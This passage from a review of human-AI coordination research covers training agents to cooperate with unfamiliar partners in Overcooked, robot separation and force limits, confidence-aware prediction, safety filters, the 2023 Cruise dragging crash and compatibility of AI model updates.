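A partner that scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that always stands in a corner scores 0 with either and has a regret of 0. When the adversary was set to minimize the agent's score instead of maximize regret, it kept choosing useless partners like this.

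The adversary can choose z but cannot alter the network that plays the partner. Without this restriction, it could create partners that recognise their own copies by a secret signal and sabotage everyone else. The restriction also limits the adversary to weaknesses that the generated partners can expose. If nobody in the recordings cooks tomatoes, the adversary probably won't reveal that the agent cannot work with someone who does.

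In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in Multi-Strategy Counter, but its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or MEP in Counter Circuit. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit, but GAMMA's 60% gain with human recordings in the same kitchen makes this doubtful. Their significance results also look too strong. One p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is implausibly small for 40 people playing six rounds each, so the test may have counted moments within a game as independent results.

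### One partner, many kitchens

Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) varies the kitchens instead of the partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts.

Jha and colleagues argue that practising in many kitchens helps agents work with new partners because it stops them relying on memorised routes. Two agents that always practise in one kitchen can learn to go to the third square from the left, for example. When the pots and counters keep moving, this fails, and the agents have to learn what the objects are for. They also meet a much wider range of situations, which had already helped Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents work with others.

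Eighty people tested the agents, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, a 2023 method in which the agent's training partner sometimes acts at random. CEC was at a disadvantage because it had never trained in either kitchen, whereas FCP and E3T had trained in the one where they were tested. In simulated tests in 100 unfamiliar kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero.

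CEC also collided with people least often, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner. Jha and colleagues suspect that moving out of the way so readily lowered its score. If so, ranking the agents by score alone would put E3T above CEC even though CEC collided with people less, which is the wrong order for a machine that could hurt someone.

### Blocking states to create new conventions

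Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get different conventions from partners without changing the kitchen. They choose a state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular passage, and reduce the partner's reward when the game comes close to it:

partner's reward = normal reward − α / (distance from the blocked state + ε).

Here α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that loses points near the left-hand passage learns to go round by the right. Some states are essential, such as picking up a plate, and a partner that avoided them would be useless. The program therefore compares the expected score with and without each block, and gradually stops using blocks that lower the score too much. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told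 which state is blocked.

The benefit is clearest in a game where four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different destination. They can divide the destinations in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their training partners and 77 with separately trained ones. With separately trained partners, agents trained with FCP averaged 236 and those trained with state blocking averaged 957.

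Forty people then each played 35 one-minute *Overcooked* games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens. State blocking had the highest score in all five. Teams averaged 2.9 soups per game with it, 2.6 with E3T, and 1.4 with either GAMMA or FCP. But Kang and colleagues had chosen the penalty separately for each kitchen, an advantage that a robot entering an unfamiliar building would not have.

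State blocking also had the fewest collisions per delivery, but this measure combines safety with productivity. If people bumped into each agent three times per game, the rate would be 1.0 per delivery with state blocking and 2.1 with FCP, even though people would be no safer with state blocking. Collisions per minute would be more useful for judging the risk to a person who works beside a machine for a whole shift.

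### Do partners or kitchens matter more?

Jha and colleagues argue that varying the environments may be a much better use of training effort than varying the partners. In one of their simple games, two agents must go to different squares. Agents trained with their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), scored 0.93 with new partners in an arrangement that was not used in training, close to the 0.955 that a perfect partner would achieve.

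Jha and colleagues also tried varying both partners and kitchens, by training E3T across many kitchens. It averaged only 28 points with new partners in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC. In 100 unfamiliar kitchens it averaged 58, compared with 42 for a version of CEC that had received extra training in a single kitchen. They think that combining random partners with changing kitchens made the training too noisy, and that a larger network and longer training might have helped.

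*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects the training partner and the kitchen together, favouring the combinations where the agent scores lowest. Twenty students did better with this agent than with three alternatives in four of five unfamiliar kitchens, but not in the hardest. The alternatives did not include FCP or any other agent trained with a varied population. The training partners were earlier versions of the agent itself, and the researchers acknowledge that this does not produce diverse strategies.

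Looking for low scores led to useless partners in GOAT, but the partners here had all learned to cooperate, so a low score was more likely to reveal a weakness in the agent. Even so, the researchers found that the low-score rule could select combinations too difficult to learn from.

A later study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combines varied partners with varied settings. Its method, CECP, trains six partners by self-play across many generated kitchens and saves a copy of each at three stages of skill. The final agent then trains with all the saved copies across many kitchens. It also learns to predict the state of the game a moment later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's actions.

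A simple foraging game shows the effect of each kind of variety separately. There are two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Agents trained with varied partners but fixed goals failed when the goals moved. CEC handled moved goals but did worse with new partners. When both the goals and the partner were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

This weakens Jha and colleagues' explanation. Changing the environment does not always stop self-play agents from forming private conventions. In Counter Circuit, agents trained across many kitchens still split into two groups, one tending to go left in a certain situation and the other tending to go up. Which kind of variety matters more is likely to depend on how many equally good conventions the task allows and how quickly partners can recognise each other's choice.

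In the human study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in a randomly assigned kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also found CECP more adaptable and less likely to get in their way. The paper graphs the scores but gives no figures for the size of the gain.

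CECP appears to adjust to its partner's skill. When one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two, CECP tends to put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner is skilled, leaving the partner to add the last one. With a less skilled partner, it more often fills the fuller pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

CECP also learns to predict the next state, so the result with human players does not show how much of its improvement over CEC comes from varied partners. In simulation, removing the prediction clearly lowered CECP's scores with new partners. People did not play with that version, so the foraging game remains the better evidence that varied partners help on their own.

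Training with more varied partners doesn't always produce a better teammate, either. The study measured how much the members of each population differed in the actions they chose in the same situations. CoMeDi's partners differed most, at 0.43, compared with 0.31 for FCP's and 0.30 for CECP's, but people scored higher with CECP than with CoMeDi. The measure counts any difference in actions, even if a person would never behave that way.

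### Can the results be compared?

| Method | What varies in training | People | Kitchens | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Partners | 114 | Five | Above three alternatives |
| GAMMA | Generated partners | 80 | Counter Circuit, Multi-Strategy Counter | 88 in Multi-Strategy Counter, compared with 64 for MEP |
| GOAT | Generated partners, chosen by regret | 40 | Counter Circuit, Multi-Strategy Counter | 38% above the best earlier method in Multi-Strategy Counter, no clear gain in Counter Circuit |
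| CEC | Kitchens | 80 | Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit | Above FCP, below E3T |
| State blocking | Partners' conventions | 40 | Five | Above six alternatives |
| CECP | Partners and kitchens | 73 | Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit | Above five alternatives |

The table cannot be read as a ranking. CECP and E3T each beat CEC, but the CECP study did not include E3T, GAMMA, GOAT or state blocking, so how CECP compares with its strongest rivals is unknown. Every row includes Counter Circuit, but only some of the agents had trained there. The amount of training also varied. Kang and colleagues trained state blocking for 30 million steps and CEC for 3 billion.

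Even the ranking of the older methods differs between studies. GAMMA improved on both FCP and MEP in the study that introduced it, but in Kang and colleagues' study people delivered fewer soups with GAMMA than with MEP. Differences in software version or training choices could explain this. Kang and colleagues also list only five generated environments for their version of CEC. If that means five kitchens in total, rather than five basic layouts to build from, their result is weak evidence about CEC as Jha and colleagues designed it.

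GAMMA, GOAT, CEC and CECP all come from overlapping teams at the University of Washington, and each team ran its own human study. An independent trial of all the main agents with the same people, in kitchens none of the agents had seen, would be more informative than another method.

Still, agents that trained with a well-chosen variety of partners or kitchens did better with people than plain self-play agents in all of these studies that compared the two.

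### What a collision costs in the game

The games with people lasted about a minute, too short for players to tire or begin to overtrust the agent. Most participants signed up online, and Liang and colleagues warn that this group may not represent people in general. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, who may share habits that other players lack.

When two cooks collide in *Overcooked*, they stay where they are, and the only penalty is the lost time. An agent trained on that score will collide any number of times if doing so helps it deliver one more soup. CEC's low collision rate is encouraging because its reward did not directly penalize collisions, but a designer could not rely on the same side effect in a warehouse. Kang and colleagues say that their method would need safety validation before real-world use.

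Most of these methods also train for the average score, which can hide a dangerous failure with a few people. An agent that scores 100 with 99 people out of 100 and 0 with the last one averages 99, so training for the average would select it over an agent that scores 95 with everyone. That may be acceptable if a score of 0 means a blocked corridor, but not if it means a crushed foot. GOAT's adversary would search for the hundredth person, but it can find only partners that its generator can imitate.

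## How can a machine stay safe when it misjudges a person?

A machine that works among strangers will sometimes misjudge one of them, however varied its training. Its designer therefore has two jobs. The first is to make the machine coordinate well when its model of its partner is right, which is the purpose of inference and varied training. The second is to prevent harm when that model is wrong, which requires protection that relies on the model as little as possible. A fence around an industrial robot prevents harm, but it also keeps people and the robot from working together.

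### Keeping enough distance to stop

Factories that remove the fence around a robot can use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot slows down as they get closer so that it can always stop before they touch. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included this method in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, incorporates much of that specification.

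The rule is that the actual distance must never fall below a "protective separation distance", Sp. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists what this depends on: the person's speed towards the robot (v_h), the robot's own speed (v_r), its reaction time (T_r), how hard it can brake, and an allowance for sensor error (C). For a robot that takes a time T_b to brake steadily to a halt,

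Sp = v_h × (T_r + T_b) + v_r × T_r + ½ × v_r × T_b + C.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and the measurement allowances total 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 m |
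| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 m |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.2 m |
| Measurement allowances | | 0.2 m |
| Total | | 1.3 m |

Most of the total is the distance the person walks, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach. The formula can also be solved for the highest safe speed at the current distance. With the same brakes, this robot could move at about 0.5 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away, and at 2.0 metres per second when they are 2.7 metres away.

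The calculation assumes that the person might walk straight at the robot at any moment, so it needs no partner model and holds even if the robot misjudges what the person wants. But the result depends on the assumed speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the robot stopped, which raises the required distance to 2.0 metres. The sensors must also detect the person throughout, which they apparently did not in the December 2024 death.

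Many robots that meet strangers fall outside these standards. Hartmann and colleagues note that the first part of the 2025 edition excludes household products, applications on mobile platforms and service robots that interact with the public. The designer of a corridor robot can use the formula, but this standard does not require it. *ANNIE* (2025) uses the 2016 specification to define safety for robots controlled by general AI models, on the grounds that these robots also work closely with people.

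### Limiting the force of contact

Some tasks, such as handing over a tool, bring people closer than the separation rule allows. The alternative is power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person while moving, provided that the contact is too weak to injure them. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* explains, the limit on force becomes a limit on the energy transferred, and this in turn limits the robot's speed. If F is the highest acceptable force on a part of the body and k is that part's stiffness, the highest safe speed is

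v = F / √(μ × k), with μ = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h),

where m_r is the moving mass of the robot and m_h is the effective mass of the body part.

As an illustration, if the moving part of a robot weighs 10 kilograms and the force limit is 140 newtons, the robot can hit a free hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre at up to 0.68 metres per second, because the light hand is pushed aside. If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't move away, so the reduced mass of the collision, μ, rises to nearly the robot's full 10 kilograms and the safe speed falls to 0.16 metres per second. A speed that is safe in open space can therefore exceed the force limit when a hand is trapped against a fixture.

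Force limits also depend on what the robot is holding, since even a gentle push with a blade can cut. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* warns that even robots that can carry only about 3 kilograms can be part of very dangerous applications. Limiting the force of contact is rarely practical for cars, so they depend mainly on distance, speed and prediction.

### Predictions that widen when they fail

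A mobile robot that prepared for every possible human movement would have to keep far away from people. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the robot instead estimate how well its model explains the person's recent behavior. The robot plans around a narrow predicted path when the fit is good and widens the region it avoids when the fit is poor.

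Their model assumes that a person at position x usually chooses the actions that lead most directly to a goal. The probability of an action u is

P(u | x; β) = exp(β × Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β × Q(x, u′)), summed over all possible actions u′.

Q(x, u) measures how well the action serves the goal. In Fisac and colleagues' example, it is the negative of the length of the walk that begins with that action. They treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, though other researchers call it the person's rationality. The robot expects the person to take the most direct route when β is high, and treats all the actions as about equally likely when β is near zero.

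The robot repeats four steps as the person walks:

1. It observes the person's latest movement.
2. It updates the probability of about ten possible values of β by Bayesian inference, favouring those that made the movement likely. Between observations it moves these probabilities slightly closer together, so that older evidence counts for less.
3. It predicts where the person could be at each future moment, weighting the predictions by the probability of each β.
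4. It rejects any planned position where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

A simplified case in which β is either 0.05 or 10 shows how quickly the robot's prediction can change. Suppose that at each step the person can go straight to the goal or take a detour that adds one metre. The probability of a detour is about 0.005% if β is 10 and 49% if β is 0.05. If the robot starts out treating both values as equally likely, then after five straight steps it assigns a 97% probability to β being 10 and a probability of less than 2% to a detour on the next step. A single detour then raises the probability that β is 0.05 to more than 99%, and the predicted probability of another detour to 49%.

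A low β lets the robot conclude that its model doesn't fit, which the doorway robot couldn't do. The person may be avoiding something the robot can't see or heading somewhere it doesn't know about, but the robot can become cautious without finding out which.

Fisac and colleagues also allow for errors in the robot's own movement. A small drone may drift from its planned path, so the planner surrounds each planned position with a box large enough to contain the largest expected drift. The safety claim therefore combines a worst-case limit on the drone's drift with a probability for the person's movement.

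To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared the adaptive method with two that used fixed confidence, one high (β = 10) and one low (β = 0.05).

| What the person did | Distance kept by the adaptive method | Time taken by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a goal the drone knew | Similar to both others | Similar to both others |
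| Walked around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about | Greater than both others | Shorter than both others |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar to both others | Several seconds shorter |

Surprisingly, the drone with permanently low confidence flew closer to people avoiding the spill than the adaptive drone did. One possible reason is that a very uncertain prediction spreads the probability over so many positions that it falls below 1% at any one spot, which can make every route look acceptable. Designers should therefore check that uncertainty makes the robot keep further away.

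The people in the experiment could not react to the drone because their walks were recordings, although the team also demonstrated the system with a real drone flying around a person. The method estimates the risk of a whole route from its most dangerous moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the risk. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be almost 10%, but the method would estimate 1%. The real total should be lower than 10%, because a person's positions from one moment to the next are closely related and the drone keeps replanning as new observations arrive.

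A prediction made with a low β still covers only the movements in the model. The simulated drone's model included only standing still and walking at about 1 metre per second, so even its most cautious prediction did not cover someone breaking into a run. The separation formula has the same weakness when someone moves faster than it assumes, but the assumed speed is a single number that an inspector can check.

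Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) later made these predictions much faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They report that robots in earlier real-world demonstrations dealt with at most two people and had to move slowly because prediction took too long. Their method follows many randomly sampled futures in parallel on a graphics processor. It makes 125 predictions per second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and they demonstrated it with a robot moving among several people.

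A machine that predicts faster can react sooner, so it needs less distance from a person to stay safe. In the factory example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required gap. But designers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. One planner that Lu and colleagues describe adds a heavy penalty only when the probability of a collision reaches 10%, ten times the limit used by Fisac and colleagues.

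### Safety filters

Some designers leave the robot's learned policy as it is and add a safety filter, a separate program that checks every command. If the policy commands a speed of 1.0 metre per second when only 0.5 is safe, the filter substitutes the closest safe command. The policy can be as hard to interpret as a large neural network, because the safety argument depends on the filter.

Filters are useful because training with a safety limit usually gives a weaker promise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard approach, in which the agent learns the policy π that maximises

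J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost of unsafe events and d is the limit. Many methods deduct a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event, and raise it when the policy exceeds the limit. But the limit applies to an average. If d allows one collision per 1,000 shifts, a policy that hits someone once in 1,000 shifts meets it exactly. A rule such as "always stay at least a metre away" has to hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such rules are hard to learn, and that designers often enforce them with an external mechanism such as a filter.

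One common type of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula for how much safety margin remains. If h is the margin, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. With α set to 2 per second and half a metre to spare, the margin may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. With 0.1 metres to spare, it may shrink by only 0.2 metres per second. The robot therefore slows down gradually instead of stopping dead at the boundary.

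Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use this approach to avoid the unnecessary halts that standard separation monitoring causes. Their filter accounts for the person's measured acceleration and predicts how close the person and robot would come if the robot had to make its worst-case stop. They tested two versions in simulation and on a real industrial arm, alongside a standard monitoring module. The second version adjusted the arm's speed, and its mean deviation from the planned path was 63% lower than the first version's. It also avoided excessive evasive manoeuvres, which probably makes the arm easier for a coworker to follow. The 63% figure doesn't show how much either version improves on the standard module.

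A filter's guarantee holds only if the sensors measure the situation correctly, the person moves no faster than the filter allows for, and at least one safe command exists. If someone steps out directly in front of a fast vehicle, every command may break the safety rule, and the filter can only choose the least bad one.

These assumptions become harder to satisfy with several decision-makers, because safety then depends on their combined actions. Suppose two robots approach each other with a metre between them, and each needs 0.6 metres to stop. If each robot's filter treats the other robot as stationary, both filters will allow the movement, and the robots will collide because together they need 1.2 metres. They could avoid this by each using only half the gap, but both would have to follow that convention. Either robot could also allow for the worst the other might do, as separation monitoring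 does with people, but this requires more space.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe learning with several agents as a young field with many open problems, including how to coordinate safety across a team when one agent's limits depend on what another does. Three of the five research problems they propose concern several agents. A proof that a filter works for one robot should therefore not count as proof that two such robots, or a robot and a person, are safe together.

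### A robot that never moves

A robot that must rule out every possible collision can become useless. Suppose a person four metres away in a corridor could walk in any direction at 1.6 metres per second, and so could reach the robot in 2.5 seconds. If the robot had to rule out any possible contact over the next three seconds, it could not go forward or stay where it was. It could only retreat until it reached a wall. Researchers call this the freezing-robot problem. In a crowd, the places that people could reach soon cover the whole floor, and the planner finds no acceptable route even though people are walking through the same space without difficulty.

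Separation monitoring avoids this because the robot must only be able to stop before contact, not guarantee that contact will never happen. In the factory example, it needs to look only half a second ahead and can keep moving at full speed until the person is 1.3 metres away. This works because the standard treats a stationary robot as safe, even if a person then walks into it.

Fisac and colleagues keep the machine from freezing by letting it accept a small risk of collision, whose limit the designer or operator sets. A limit of 1% makes sense under the s/C rule from the corridor example only if a collision is at most about 100 times as bad as the delay. That limit may be reasonable for a hand-sized drone but is far too lax for a forklift.

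Another solution is to assume that people will cooperate. Lu and colleagues describe prediction methods in which everyone in a group always helps to avoid a collision. A robot that uses one can enter a crowd because the method predicts that people will make room. But people don't always do so, and someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot. The robot can limit the damage by using the cooperative prediction to choose its route while moving slowly enough to stop if someone doesn't make room, in which case it loses some time.

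### Stops that surprise other drivers

Even a stationary machine can be unsafe on a road, because the people behind it also have to stop. On 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped at an intersection in Denver, and the car behind it stopped too. A third car then hit the second and pushed it into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously hurt. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, the two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross and then crossed. One of the drivers reported seeing nobody crossing.

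The intersection had no stop sign or marked crosswalk, but state law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians there. Police cited the driver of the third car for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash. The second car stopped in time, which supports this finding. Even so, if Waymo's account is right, the drivers behind may not have known that the Waymo was stopping for a pedestrian, because brake lights show that a car is slowing but not why.

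The harder a car brakes, the more it depends on the driver behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 mph and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the following driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, about 8 metres is enough. But the front car then takes 21 metres to stop instead of 8, so it has to start braking earlier. An uncertain prediction can help it do this. The car can begin to slow gently when a pedestrian might step out, and brake hard only if one does.

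The federal road safety regulator NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events in Cruise's driverless taxis and concluded that they had contributed to ten crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that four of these crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. That is roughly one crash per 760 events, but the count includes every stop above a certain force, even those that prevented something worse.

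In its recall notice, Cruise gave several reasons why its cars might brake unexpectedly, including that the software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely behind. NHTSA had opened its investigation after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from the rear. In these cases, the car's reaction to a possible collision may have helped cause it. Cruise updated the software, and its data showed fewer hard-braking incidents afterwards.

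Waymo's lower rate of being rear-ended suggests that driverless operation does not have to cause sudden stops, but the evidence is thin. Teoh and colleagues calculated the 40% reduction from only 13 such crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the true difference could be zero.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 while carrying out a fallback action, pulling over after a collision. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Parts of the reports are heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

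| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead while the Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, by which time it has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
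| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car initially predicted, correctly, that the pedestrian would leave its lane before it arrived. But it accelerated towards her because of that prediction, which left less time to deal with anything unexpected. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The car could still have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

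After the impact, the car tried to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of another crash. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it treated pulling out of traffic as the safer choice. The car began moving after only a twentieth of a second. Staying still required little more than working brakes, while pulling over safely required information about what was around and underneath the car, whose sensors had lost track of a person during the collision.

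The camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. A check on the car's own movement finally stopped it. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the motion, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Like the robot that detects when its predictions no longer fit, the car reacted to a mismatch without identifying the cause.

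Cruise probably also designed its cars to pull over because excessive caution had caused problems. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic, may have influenced the design. Such criticism gives a company a reason to make its cars move again quickly. But when a car has just hit something that may be a person, saving a few seconds hardly justifies moving before it is clear that doing so is safe.

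Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still after the October collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the pedestrian survived with severe injuries, and that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging.

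Koopman's rule is that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. If it hasn't, it should wait for a remote operator. Cruise's remote staff connected to its car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Staying still will not always be right, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

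## What happens when the task, the team or the machine changes?

On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries loads around a site. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that an area it used to keep out of now counted as "free". The vehicle put down a pallet of tiles there, pinning the worker between that pallet and another. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, which failed. The worker went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* takes this account from OSHA accident record 116785.015.

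Anyone who had watched the vehicle stay out of that area would have had good reason to feel safe there. The new software made that experience misleading, though the floor and the work may have looked the same. The account leaves out who changed the software and whether anyone told the worker. If nobody did, the worker and the person who made the change miscoordinated, since either could probably have prevented the injury by knowing what the other knew.

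Partners' expectations can go out of date in four ways:

| What changes | Example | What may stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A hospital replaces its patient-record software | The machine's reading of its inputs |
| Goal | A crew finishes unloading and starts packing | Each partner's guess about what the others will do next |
| Team | A temporary worker or another company's robot joins | What partners assume about each other's skills and habits |
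| Machine | A vehicle's software opens up a new area | What people expect the machine to do |

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how a diagnostic system can get worse even if its software never changes. For example, a celebrity's illness may lead many more people to get tested for a rare condition, so the mix of patients no longer matches the system's training data. Developers update systems to keep up with such changes, but each update can make what users have learned about the system out of date.

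### How a better machine can make a worse team

Suppose an inspection system classifies 80 matt parts correctly and 20 shiny parts incorrectly. An inspector who has noticed this pattern accepts the system's results for the matt parts and checks the shiny ones personally, getting 18 of them right. Together they get 98 of the 100 parts right. The developer then releases a version that gets 85 right, and the inspector continues to check only the shiny parts.

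| Version | System alone | With the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 20 errors on shiny parts | 80 | 98 |
| New: 15 errors on shiny parts | 85 | 98 |
| New: 15 errors on matt parts | 85 | 83 |

In the last row, the system judges five more parts correctly than before, but the team judges 15 fewer correctly. The inspector spends time on shiny parts that no longer need checking and accepts wrong verdicts on matt ones. If the new errors follow a pattern the inspector can learn, the team may eventually do slightly better than it did at first, but faulty parts will get through in the meantime.

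Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it preserves what users have learned to rely on. Their measure is

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

It is 100% for the update in the second row and 65/80, or about 81%, for the one in the third.

They also tested the effect on people. In the version of the study reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), participants made decisions with an AI adviser for 150 rounds. The adviser was right 80% of the time until round 75, when the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better after the update if it was compatible. If the update introduced errors where the old adviser had been reliable, performance fell, then stabilised as people learned the new pattern. Hatherley points out that this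 relearning period could be dangerous where decisions affect health or safety.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such updates. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard methods did not produce compatible ones, and training on more data could raise accuracy while leaving compatibility low. They therefore changed what the new version learns to minimise:

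loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

A higher λ penalizes new errors more heavily in training, which usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that developers can sometimes gain compatibility without losing much accuracy. When compatibility would lower accuracy too much, users will need a good explanation of what has changed.

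The score has a weakness as a safety measure because it counts every preserved success equally. A guided vehicle could behave as before in 999 places out of 1,000 and still injure someone in the last one. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) partly addresses this by giving more weight to compatibility with each user's own experience. In a test where groups such as husbands and wives stood in for individual users, the best version for each group improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the gain varied widely.

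Making a new version compatible with the last one can't help people who misunderstood the machine from the start. A driver who wrongly believes that a car will brake for every stopped vehicle needs that belief corrected, even if the new version behaves exactly like the old one.

### Language models that forget right answers

A language model may get a question wrong that its predecessor got right. Researchers call this a negative flip. The share of the old version's correct answers that flip is one minus the compatibility score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a Qwen model that correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

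*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flips, where an updated model does worse than the old one, in more than 60% of cases for some combinations of update and task. The highest rates should be interpreted cautiously because in text summarisation even a slight drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. Updates that improved a model slightly tended to cause more flips than those that improved it a lot. Training a small add-on to favour compatibility with the old model reduced the flip rate by about 41% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

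Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update, so that a system could send those questions back to the old model. They studied small open models released between 2023 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted these errors well when the old answer was already known to be right. Its score on the main test was between 0.82 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without that knowledge, which a deployed system rarely has, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

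Sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model also loses some of the new model's improvements. Sheng and Lu discuss three updates in detail, and switching gave a clear net gain for only one of them, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of programming problems. They also picked the warning signal after seeing the results. Keeping the old version available is still useful if an update goes badly wrong, but automatic switching between versions isn't yet a reliable safeguard.

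Separate updates can also make two copies of the same system behave differently. In Hatherley's example, two hospitals each update the same diagnostic system with their own patients' data. A doctor who works at both enters identical symptoms and gets a different diagnosis at each. The doctor's experience with the system at one hospital can therefore mislead them at the other, even if neither copy changes during their shift.

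### Showing people what has changed

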